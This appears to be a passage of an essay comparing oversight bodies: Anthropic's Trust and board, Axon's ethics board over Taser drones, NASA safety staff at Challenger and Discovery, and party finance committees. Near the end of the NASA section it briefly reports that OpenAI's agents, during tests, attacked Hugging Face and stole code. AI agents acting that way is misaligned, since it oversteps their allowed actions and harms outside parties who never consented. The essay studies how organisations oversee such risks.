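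Anthropic gave up revenue from its best model without any rule forcing it to, which is evidence that its managers take some risks seriously. It is much weaker evidence about the board and the Trust. If the executives had wanted to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, the policy had no cyber threshold that a worried trustee could have cited. The approval right would probably not have applied either, because Anthropic could hardly have justified releasing a model with such a large lead by citing what other models could already do.

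### How quickly the Trust could change a release

The Trust's main power is over the board. A special class of shares generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now held most of the seven seats. The Trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes a spokesperson as saying in 2023 that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the 2026 filing does not give it that power either.

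The Trust has one formal right to advance notice. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written before the listing, describes this right as covering certain key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. It fits a merger much better than a model launch, because executives can approve a launch without any action by the board.

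Suppose the trustees learn that the executives have approved a release the trustees consider dangerous, and the directors ignore their advice. The trustees would have to replace some of the directors and wait for the new board to instruct Amodei to stop the release. The durations below are assumptions to show the possible range.

| Step | A Trust that has prepared | A Trust that has not |
|---|---|---|
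| Trustees study the report and agree to act | 2 days | 2 weeks |
| They find new directors | No time, because they keep a list | 2 months |
| They remove the old directors and elect the new ones | 1 day | 1 day |
| The new board hears the executives and votes | 2 days | 2 weeks |
| Total | 5 days | About 3 months |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming that the model had reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks. On that timetable, even a well-prepared Trust could only have had the model withdrawn after its launch.

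The trustees might not need to remove any directors. Their chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, could call the directors, who know that the Trust can replace them, and the board could meet the same evening. The power would probably work this way in practice, and it could be as quick as a veto. But it works only if the trustees hear about the release in time and the directors agree with them. The directors are not the Trust's delegates, and they have their own legal duties.

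Dismissing directors over a single launch would also alarm customers, staff and investors, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, recalls assuring worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Trustees would understandably be reluctant to contradict that assurance.

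The power to appoint directors is more useful for changing the rules before a dispute. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. Directors chosen by the Trust could refuse to approve the next version unless it required the executives to notify them, say, two weeks before releasing a model above a certain capability level.

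### After the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by 20 November 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The Trust kept its power to elect and remove most of the directors. But the listing introduced a special share for the seven founders, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees received shares that can vote only on certain matters.

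Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could already change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later established the voting thresholds from state records, but all of its author's concerns remained in some form.

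If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the Trust now include the chief executive whose decisions it might oppose. To overrule it, he would need the support of the other founders and the employees, some of whom might side with the Trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, so it may be slow to challenge the company over a technical risk.

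Outside investors have much less influence. Google and Broadcom, both suppliers to Anthropic, bought shares when it listed, but Anthropic issues mainly non-voting shares to such business partners. An investor who wants a model released sooner can complain or sell, but cannot easily replace the board.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, so its directors can take investors' losses into account when they decide on safety. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must disregard stockholders' interests in such decisions. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which should make a postponed launch easier to defend. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety.

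Once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. This will make little difference to a release decision if the Trust can still remove its appointees at any time. If the Trust had to wait for their terms to end, replacing all of them could take two to three years.

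## Axon's ethics board, overtaken by an announcement in 2022

Axon Enterprise makes the Taser stun gun and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an outside board of experts to advise it on the ethics of its AI products. The board could only advise, so it had less formal power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trustees, but Axon had promised to consult it early. In May 2022 the members voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Less than three weeks later, Axon announced that it was developing such drones for schools, after giving the board about two days' notice. Nine of the twelve members resigned and Axon paused the project, but in September 2023 it was still exploring armed drones.

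### What Axon promised the board

The board began with specialists in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and policing, and had eleven members by 2019. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's job was to guide and advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon chose the first members, and later ones joined at the board's suggestion. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. That is probably too little to make leaving difficult for established professors and former police chiefs.

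At their first meeting the members adopted operating principles, written as commitments from Axon, to secure the information and independence they needed. The 2019 report urges the company to keep involving the board as early as possible in the development of a new product, because members can then suggest changes before they become too expensive to make. The members had already once learned of a product only shortly before the meeting that was due to discuss it. They saw no ill intent, and Axon responded by scheduling the meetings around its product timetable.

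The members also signed confidentiality agreements, so they could speak freely about a product only after Axon had made it public. This was one reason some civil rights advocates were reluctant to join.

### Face recognition, 2019

Face recognition took up more of the board's early meetings than any other subject. The members concluded that it was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with women and people of colour. They asked Axon to commit not to develop products that match faces to a database.

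Axon agreed on 27 June 2019, the day the report came out, according to *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) by the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that provided the board's staff. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said in a statement quoted by Complex that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

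This recommendation was easy to accept because Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, so it had no launch to cancel or customers to disappoint. The words "at this time" also left it free to change its mind. Products Axon was already building provide better evidence of the board's influence. According to the Policing Project, Axon adopted nearly all of the board's ethical advice on Fleet 3, its first product that reads licence plates automatically. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected.

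### The vote on a police trial

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the deliberations that followed. The nine members who later resigned wrote it with the Policing Project. They had a grievance by then, but the report gives the arguments on both sides of the vote.

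A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. The board considered only these encounters, where a drone armed with a Taser might save the person's life. It first designed a trial with the strictest safeguards it could think of. For example, a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before each use, and lawmakers would have to authorise the police department to use it. The members then voted on whether Axon should run the trial, even with these safeguards.

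Four members supported a trial in a few cities because American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and the trial might show how to reduce that number. The other eight doubted that the safeguards would work, since the safeguards relied on police departments to enforce their own rules. If the trial succeeded, Axon might also sell the drones to much less careful departments. Everyone on the board found the decision difficult.

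### Two days' notice

Axon (2022) confirmed in its announcement that a majority of the board had voted against police use of the drones. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) gives the count as 8 to 4. Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) describes the email of 31 May, and Dastin and Dave's Reuters article *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022) reports the events of 5 June.

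| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The board votes 8 to 4 against a police trial. |
| 24 May | A gunman kills 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. |
| 31 May | An Axon employee emails the board's chair, Barry Friedman, about the plan for schools. He calls an emergency meeting that night. |
| 2 June | Axon announces that it has formally begun development. The board objects publicly. |
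| 3 June | Smith defends the plan in an interview and answers questions on Reddit. |
| 5 June | A board member tells Reuters that nine members are resigning. Axon pauses the project. |
| 6 June | The nine publish their resignation statement. |

The email described a different plan from the one the board had voted on. Axon now wanted to station drones inside schools, fly them remotely with the help of camera networks and stop a gunman in less than 60 seconds. According to Friedman and colleagues, the board had briefly discussed school shootings but had never evaluated drones as a response to them. As with GPT-4 Turbo, someone had to decide whether a changed product needed its own review. The case for a new review was much clearer here, because the plan put the weapon among children and added constant surveillance, which the board had warned Axon against for years.

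The members had time to object to the plan but not to review it. Friedman told The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, a step he said the operating principles required. The board's response, reprinted in part by the drone news site UAS Vision, called the decision "deeply regrettable". The response was unanimous, according to the Associated Press reports in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, so members who had supported the police trial also objected to how Axon had handled this plan.

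Axon was at least more open with its advisers than OpenAI was with its directors about ChatGPT. It told them before the launch, admitted publicly that most of them had opposed the earlier proposal, and asked them to "re-engage". But the admission came about 1,200 words into the press release, according to Protocol. Axon had also already set targets of a proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024. The members could still advise on how to build the drones, but Axon had already decided to develop them.

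Smith defended the timing of the announcement, telling the Associated Press that if he waited another six months, people would forget the pain of Uvalde and "focus a lot more on what could go wrong". He agreed with the board that many questions remained, and said he had gone public so that more people could discuss them. Friedman replied that school shootings were a crisis, but that Axon had no reason to rush because its drones were a couple of years away even on its own best timeline.

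Smith could have published the idea as a proposal, with the board's objections beside it, without announcing that development had begun. That would still have let him make his case while the public was listening, which a company may reasonably want to do. His worry about waiting also weakens his case, because he expected people to think harder about the risks in six months' time, and he had set up the board to think about those risks.

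Smith also explained on Reddit why the board had no governing rights. Axon sells to the police, so he wanted advisers who were sceptical of them. If such a board could overrule the company, he argued, Axon would have to balance it with more people sympathetic to the police, and the board would no longer serve its purpose. This is a fair objection to a permanent veto, but a right to delay an announcement for a few weeks would have left the final decision with him.

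### Why Axon paused

Axon announced the project despite the vote and the private appeals. EFF, a digital rights group with a staff member on the board, urged people to challenge Smith in his Reddit session on 3 June. There he explained, among other things, how drones could move through special vents in school walls. The same day, the Associated Press quoted Friedman calling the idea "crackpot" and another member, the law professor Ryan Calo, saying that resignations would not surprise him. Smith said he hoped the members would stay, but he kept to the plan despite this first public criticism.

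Two days later Wael Abd-Almageed, an engineer on the board, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving, and Axon announced the pause. Smith attributed the pause to "feedback". He also called it unfortunate that members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions, so he knew about the resignations when he explained the pause.

The timing suggests that the resignations were the deciding factor, though Axon may have changed its mind over the weekend regardless. A critic quoted by Gizmodo credited both the public outcry and the resignations. The two are hard to separate because board members were among the most prominent critics, and the press was interested in them mainly because Axon had chosen them. Investor pressure is a less likely explanation, since Axon's shares had risen nearly 6% on the announcement.

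Axon also had little to lose by stopping beyond some embarrassment, because it had no finished product to withdraw. In a statement quoted by Police Magazine, Smith conceded that the company's passion for finding solutions had "led us to move quickly". He described the school drone as "an idea, not a product" and said the delivery date had never been a launch timeline. If school districts had already placed orders, the same nine resignations might have achieved much less.

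### What Axon did next

Axon did not give up the idea. In January 2023 it was promoting armed drones at its own conference, according to the Policing Project (2023). In April it described them as an early concept for "a longer time horizon", and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon had planned to have a proof of concept in 2023. In September of that year, a spokesperson told The Markup that the company was still exploring the concept in research and development and had nothing for sale. He added that interest was highest in "areas of public safety", which may mean Axon was moving away from schools and back towards the police use that eight members had voted against.

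In September 2022, about three months after the resignations, Axon replaced its advisers with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. The company calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice-president leads it, and it advises on only "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found neither public reports from the council nor its operating principles on Axon's website, and the old board's reports seemed to have been removed. Axon did not directly answer whether the council was advising it on armed drones.

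One shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon abandon the drones and complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not respond when The Markup asked about the analysis behind this figure. The old board would have been well placed to question the figure, because Axon had funded a review, at the members' request, of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force. The evidence was mixed.

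### The limits of resigning

The nine members probably delayed the project, but they could resign only once, and resigning ended their access to Axon's plans. As board members, they had seen products before the public did and could question the engineers, and employees could bring ethical concerns to a designated member. After leaving, the nine could still publish their report on Project ION, but confidentiality agreements limited its product information to what Axon had already made public. The old board disbanded soon afterwards.

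The same agreements made it hard for members to resign effectively any earlier. If the eight who opposed the police trial had left right after the vote in May, they could not have told the public about the weapon, which Axon had not yet announced. Their protest became powerful only after Axon announced its plan, when the company also had the most to lose by backing down. Members can threaten to resign more than once while staying on the board, but Smith did not change course when they publicly raised the possibility on 3 June.

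Members who stayed would also have lent their reputations to a company that had just ignored them, and Smith was already citing the board's public dissent as proof that it was "not a whitewash". This concern seems to have extended beyond the opponents of armed drones. Eight members had voted against the trial, but nine resigned. If the board had twelve members, as its former members and Reuters report, at least one supporter of the trial must have left too. However, the Policing Project's press release from the day of the resignations, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), gives the number of members as thirteen.

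## NASA's safety staff, absent in 1986 and overruled in 2006

Axon overruled its ethics board on one plan and then left it out of the decision on another. At NASA, these two failures happened separately, in two space shuttle launches. In January 1986, engineers at a contractor advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the discussion, and the officials responsible for the launch never heard about the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching Discovery. The Administrator, who runs the agency, heard their arguments and decided to fly anyway, and Discovery returned safely.

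### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. NASA had called off a launch that day because of crosswinds and planned to try again at 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about -6°C) overnight, which worried engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets. Each booster's joints had rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

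Thiokol first raised the problem at 5:45 p.m. in a call with the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA in charge of the boosters. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, had not heard a recommendation to delay and decided not to tell Aldrich.

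A second call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 participants. Thiokol recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, in January 1985, hot gas had leaked past the first seal and left a long arc of black grease behind it. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he had no data to quantify the risk.

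George Hardy, the deputy head of engineering at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against it. This gave Thiokol's managers something close to a veto. They asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again with photographs and a sketch. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, told the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. they told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching.

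Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. But that evening he felt he had to prove that the boosters would fail, and he could not. A veto is much less effective if its holders believe they must prove that a disaster will happen.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, denied having directed them to reconsider. He argued that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. Such a limit might have kept the shuttle on the ground until April. His objection was reasonable against a permanent rule but weak against a delay of a few hours or a day. Thiokol had suggested in the first call that NASA wait until noon or the afternoon,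 and NASA had just accepted a day's delay because of wind.

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea. They did not mention the O-rings, because Mulloy thought his level of management had resolved the matter. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said, in hindsight, that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The Commission also thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

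A separate warning did reach Aldrich. On the morning of the launch, at the meeting where managers decided to proceed, representatives of Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, said they could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly with so much ice on the launch pad. The president of Rockwell's space transportation division meant this as advice not to launch, but NASA's managers did not take it that way, and the Commission also found it ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident, but Rockwell failed to make its objection understood before the decision because nobody at the meeting said "no-go".

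### What the Rogers Commission called the silent safety program

After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. No one from the safety staff had taken part in the teleconference or sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

Even if Marshall had invited its safety staff, they would have been in an awkward position. Their director reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. Hardy, the science and engineering director's deputy, was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice. A safety engineer who sided with Thiokol would have had to contradict a superior in front of more than thirty people.

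NASA also had too few safety staff. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency, but only two of his twenty staff worked on shuttle reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. After the first test flights, NASA declared the shuttle "operational" and apparently concluded that routine flights needed less safety work. Marshall's safety staff shrank while the number of flights grew.

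Important information had stopped reaching the programme's managers well before the teleconference. In 1985, after serious O-ring damage on an earlier flight, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal warning that the problem was serious enough to justify not flying. Mulloy waived it for six launches in a row. Marshall did not tell the programme's managers about the constraint, though NASA's rules required it to. In 1983, the safety director at the Johnson Space Center had proposed a rule change that ended most reporting of safety problems to those managers. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

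The safety staff had also failed to do the analysis that Boisjoly needed. Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had O-ring damage or leakage in the main booster joints, but more than half of the flights from the tenth on did. Marshall's head of quality said that once someone assembled the figures properly, the result "just jumps off the page at you". A safety engineer who joined the call at 8:45 p.m. with nothing prepared would probably have changed little, but one who had tracked the damage for two years could at least have shown that the problem was getting worse.

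NASA also had an outside board, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Its members looked at subjects ranging from tyres to spare parts, but the Commission found no sign that they had ever examined the booster joint. A more specialised panel on crew safety had stopped work by 1981, partly because NASA expected to need it only during the shuttle's development and testing.

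### The Columbia board's answer

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A 1.67-pound piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The chairman of the investigating board blamed both the foam and "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", Warwick reported for the aviation site FlightGlobal.

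NASA had told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* concluded that this "did not reflect reality". Shuttle safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for a fuller assessment. They also depended on the shuttle programme for funding, so the managers whose decisions they reviewed could affect how much they reviewed.

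The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical requirements and have an approval right over every exception to them, rather than over each launch. Under this system, Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint on his own, and by the sixth request someone outside the booster project would have had good reason to ask what was wrong.

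In NASA's version of the idea, the Administrator delegated the authority to the chief engineer, who could pass it on to specialists whom the projects neither paid nor supervised. This made the people checking the shuttle programme more independent of its managers, but not of the Administrator. In 2017 the agency began a study of whether the arrangement still met the Columbia board's intent, according to meeting minutes from NASA (2018).

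### Two no-go votes in June 2006

Discovery's mission STS-121 was only the second shuttle flight after the loss of Columbia. On the first, in 2005, a one-pound piece of foam had come off the tank. NASA removed the foam structures responsible. The main remaining concern was 37 smaller foam structures called ice-frost ramps, which covered metal fittings on the tank to stop ice from forming. A new ramp design failed in a wind tunnel, so Administrator Michael Griffin and other senior managers decided in the spring to keep the old one for the next few flights.

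Engineers classified the ramps as "probable/catastrophic". *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally categorised as an "unacceptable risk". *Hale says no pressure due to 2010 shuttle deadline* (Harwood, 2006) reports that Wayne Hale, the programme manager, supported the rating mainly to bring the problem to more senior managers. He thought the risk was too great for a programme manager to accept alone. In 1986, by contrast, Reinartz had decided not to pass Thiokol's warning on to Aldrich, who then held Hale's job.

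The readiness review took place on 16 and 17 June, two weeks before the planned launch. At the end, every member of the review board voted to fly except Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that both then crossed out "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the official certificate and wrote in their objections by hand. O'Connor's note began "I am no go based on loss of vehicle risk".

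SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) records the press conference where Griffin explained his decision the same day. "Advisors advise", he said, and the Administrator has to decide. His main reason was that falling foam endangered the shuttle but not the crew. The foam could not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, and astronauts who found serious damage could shelter on the International Space Station. The station could support them for about 82 days. NASA would call for a rescue shuttle by the tenth day, which could launch about 41 days later, leaving roughly a month to spare.

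A weakness of the plan, which O'Connor acknowledged, was that the rescue shuttle would have had the same ice-frost ramps, since there was no time to change them.

Griffin also wanted to finish the space station before 2010, when the government planned to retire the shuttle. If he waited, he might have to fit six flights into the last year, which would also be dangerous. He said it was not the job of the chief engineer or the head of safety to worry about the schedule four years ahead. That is true, and it is why the Columbia board wanted technical reviewers with no responsibility for the schedule.

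He also disagreed with the risk rating, because ramp foam had not destroyed a shuttle in 114 flights with these ramps. The strength of this argument depends on what "probable" meant, and the press accounts differ. Harwood (2006), in *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*, took it to cover the 17 remaining flights, while his report on the no-go votes gives about 100 flights. Suppose it meant an even chance of losing a shuttle over that period.

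| Period for an even chance of loss | Risk on each flight | Chance of 114 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 17 flights | 4% | 1% |
| 100 flights | 0.7% | 45% |

The flight record is strong evidence that the engineers were too pessimistic if we use the shorter period, but it provides very little evidence either way if we use the longer one.

### Why the two officials did not appeal

Both men accepted that the crew could take refuge on the station. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they said that they still wanted the ramps redesigned before the flight but that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open". O'Connor told reporters that the risk was only just in the unacceptable range. He thought that it was too high for the shuttle programme to accept, but that the Administrator was entitled to do so.

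An appeal would also have gone to Griffin. Harwood reports that a dissent normally led to another review at a higher level, but that Griffin had attended this one and formally accepted the risk before the two men signed. Having him there saved time and let him hear the engineers directly, but it also meant that nobody new to the question reviewed it afterward. Griffin had already agreed in the spring to fly with the old ramps, and Discovery had been on the launch pad since May. NASA heard the two men before the final decision, but after it had put a good deal of work into the launch.

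NASA's managers described the review as proof that the agency's culture had changed, which they had an obvious interest in saying three years after Columbia. The handwritten notes are better evidence of change, because the certificates for Challenger's flight in 1986 had contained nothing about the O-rings.

### What a safe landing can prove

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed on 17 July. Griffin's decision has to be judged on what he knew on 17 June, including how reliable the rescue plan was. The landing does not show that he was right, because even if each flight carried a 4% risk of losing the shuttle, 96 flights in 100 would have returned. Losing the shuttle would not by itself have shown that he was reckless either, since he had openly accepted a small risk of that.

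| | Challenger, 1986 | Discovery, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the main discussion and the planned launch | About 13 hours | Two weeks |
| NASA's safety staff | Not invited | Took part and voted |
| Written record | Thiokol's final fax recommended launch | Two handwritten dissents |
| Who overrode the objection | Nobody in the senior launch chain knew of it | Griffin, who gave his reasons publicly |
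| Fallback for the crew | None if a booster failed | Space station and rescue shuttle |

The safety staff's presence in 2006 did not change the launch date. The fallback plan probably did more to protect the astronauts than the votes did, and Scolese and O'Connor might well have appealed if there had been no such plan. But the votes forced Griffin to explain publicly why he thought the plan was good enough.

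### How far this applies to software

A two-day review with 250 people makes sense for a machine that had flown 114 times in 25 years, but an AI developer could not hold one for every small update to a chatbot. It could still copy Hale's use of the risk rating and require certain findings to go to a more senior person. At OpenAI in June 2026, on-call staff traced an alert to misbehaving agents and let the test continue. If a risk rating had required them to call someone senior, that person would have decided instead.

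Frequent releases also make exceptions feel normal. Mulloy's six waivers covered less than a year of shuttle flights, and a software company could grant as many in a month. Someone has to count these waivers, as Marshall's safety staff should have counted the damaged seals. But a long record of harmless releases is less reassuring than Griffin's 114 flights, because each new model may be able to do things earlier ones could not.

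Going ahead over an objection is easier to defend when the company can undo the release. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day in April 2025, but NASA could not call back a shuttle once its boosters had ignited, and a developer cannot take back model weights it has published. A fallback also works only if people notice the damage in time. Discovery's crew could inspect their shuttle in orbit, whereas Columbia's crew did not know about the hole in the wing. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and switching them off could not undo the theft of code.

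The people at risk also differ. Astronauts are trained and know they may die, but the Rogers Commission still thought NASA should have told Challenger's crew about the ice. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. An AI executive who overrides a safety committee may be accepting a risk on behalf of people who have never heard of the model.

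## Political parties and the Labour loans, the SNP accounts and the SPD member votes

Political parties have a problem similar to that of AI developers. Their members elect treasurers and committees to check the leadership, but the leader's staff keep the accounts and conduct the negotiations, often with an election only weeks away. In Britain, the Labour Party's treasurer found out in March 2006 that the party had borrowed nearly £14 million around the previous year's general election. Labour's officers then changed the rules for later loans. In 2021, three people resigned from the finance committee of the Scottish National Party (SNP) over the party's finances and governance, leaving little more than a record of their objections. The party's chief executive later admitted embezzling about £400,000. Members of Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) also see a coalition agreement late, when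 it is finished, but they still influence the decision because the party cannot join the government unless they approve the agreement.

### Labour's loans, 2005 and 2006

Twelve wealthy people lent Labour £13.95 million for the election of 5 May 2005, more than three-quarters of what the party spent on its national campaign. British law required parties to publish the names of large donors, but not of people who lent money on commercial terms, so the party's elected officers could not learn of the loans from public filings.

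Tony Blair, the prime minister and Labour leader, had nominated several of the lenders to the House of Lords. The loans became public in March 2006, after the commission that vets nominees questioned those nominations. On 15 March Jack Dromey, Labour's elected treasurer, announced that neither he nor the chair of the party's National Executive Committee (NEC) had known about the loans. Blair acknowledged that he had.

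Dromey had an obvious interest in saying this, because a treasurer who knew about the loans would have shared the blame. Charles Clarke, the home secretary, publicly questioned how well Dromey had been doing his job. This was reasonable, because a party that spends far more than it raises must be getting the money from somewhere. But Dromey also had a full-time job as a senior trade union official, and he depended on the party's staff to tell him what the party had signed.

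By then Labour had spent the money and still owed it. The NEC could not undo the loans, and refusing to repay them would have been worse than having borrowed the money. At its meeting on 21 March, it could only decide that its elected officers would oversee such borrowing in future. If the rules had required the treasurer's signature on every large loan, Dromey could have asked a year earlier why these supporters were lending money instead of giving it. The leadership might still have persuaded him to sign, because the party had an election to pay for and did not have to disclose the loans.

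Within months, the government added loans to an election bill already before Parliament, and from September 2006 parties had to report loans above £5,000 and name the lenders. This also gives treasurers some protection, because a leader who knows a loan will soon be public gains much less by hiding it from colleagues. However, parties report a loan only after taking it.

The police investigated whether anyone had offered seats in the Lords in return for money. They arrested several people and questioned Blair as a witness. In July 2007 the Crown Prosecution Service announced that there was not enough evidence to charge anybody. That decision dealt with possible crimes. It did not address whether Labour's officers should have known about the loans, and they could have been kept uninformed without anyone breaking the law.

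### The SNP's finance committee, 2021

Unlike Dromey, the members of the SNP's finance committee suspected that something was wrong, and they asked about it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2020 | Peter Murrell, the chief executive, uses £112,050 of party money to finish paying for a motorhome. |
| February 2021 | The party's National Executive Committee (NEC) approves the budget. |
| 20 March 2021 | The NEC hears why three members of the finance committee have resigned. |
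| 25 March 2021 | Police receive a complaint about the party's finances. |
| 29 May 2021 | Douglas Chapman, the treasurer, resigns. |
| July 2021 | Police open an investigation. |
| September 2022 | The party's auditors reportedly give notice. |
| October 2022 | Murrell's embezzlement ends. |
| 5 April 2023 | Police arrest Murrell and search his home and the party's headquarters. |
| 23 June 2026 | A judge sentences Murrell to five years and three months in prison. |

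Chapman had invited Allison Graham, Cynthia Guthrie and Frank Ross onto the Finance and Audit Committee to strengthen it before the Scottish election of May 2021. Their tasks included approving the annual budget, according to Holyrood's *SNP finance committee members who quit over accounts break silence* (2026). They resigned after six weeks because they were concerned about the party's financial health and governance.

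Guthrie and Graham described those weeks in LBC's *'It was a pantomime'*, an interview they gave after Murrell went to prison. No court has tested their account, and they clearly felt badly treated. They said Murrell asked the committee to approve a budget for a financial year that had already begun, and Ross noticed that one column of figures was out by £1.5 million. They asked for basic information on members and income, and sent Murrell a spreadsheet to fill in, but never got the numbers. The committee refused to approve the budget, but the NEC passed it after seeing a pie chart on a video call.

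If they are right, the committee's approval was only advisory, because a higher body could pass the budget without it. Their refusal did not delay the vote. A power to delay it would have been more useful here, since an unexplained £1.5 million was a good reason to wait a week.

Graham also sat on the NEC. The day after the three resigned, she read a joint statement to the committee so that every member would hear it, the minutes would record it and the external auditors could consult it. Nicola Sturgeon, who was the party's leader, Scotland's first minister and Murrell's wife, told the same meeting that the party's finances had never been stronger. In a recording described in the BBC's *Leaked video shows Sturgeon dismiss finance concern*, she asked members to be careful about suggesting otherwise, because "we depend on donors to donate".

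The election was less than seven weeks away, and Sturgeon could remember years when the party had been close to bankruptcy. Any leader would worry about a rumour that might frighten off donors during a campaign. But her argument would apply equally to a false rumour and a true warning, and only the accounts could show which this was. The two-minute clip does not show whether anyone offered to show the committee the figures it had asked for.

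Most of Axon's ethics board resigned publicly in 2022, and the company paused its project the same day. Graham, Guthrie and Ross did not publicly confirm their resignations until 2026, when they said they had not wanted to compromise the legal process. Their silence protected the investigation and probably the party's fundraising, but it also let the leadership ignore their statement without having to answer questions about it.

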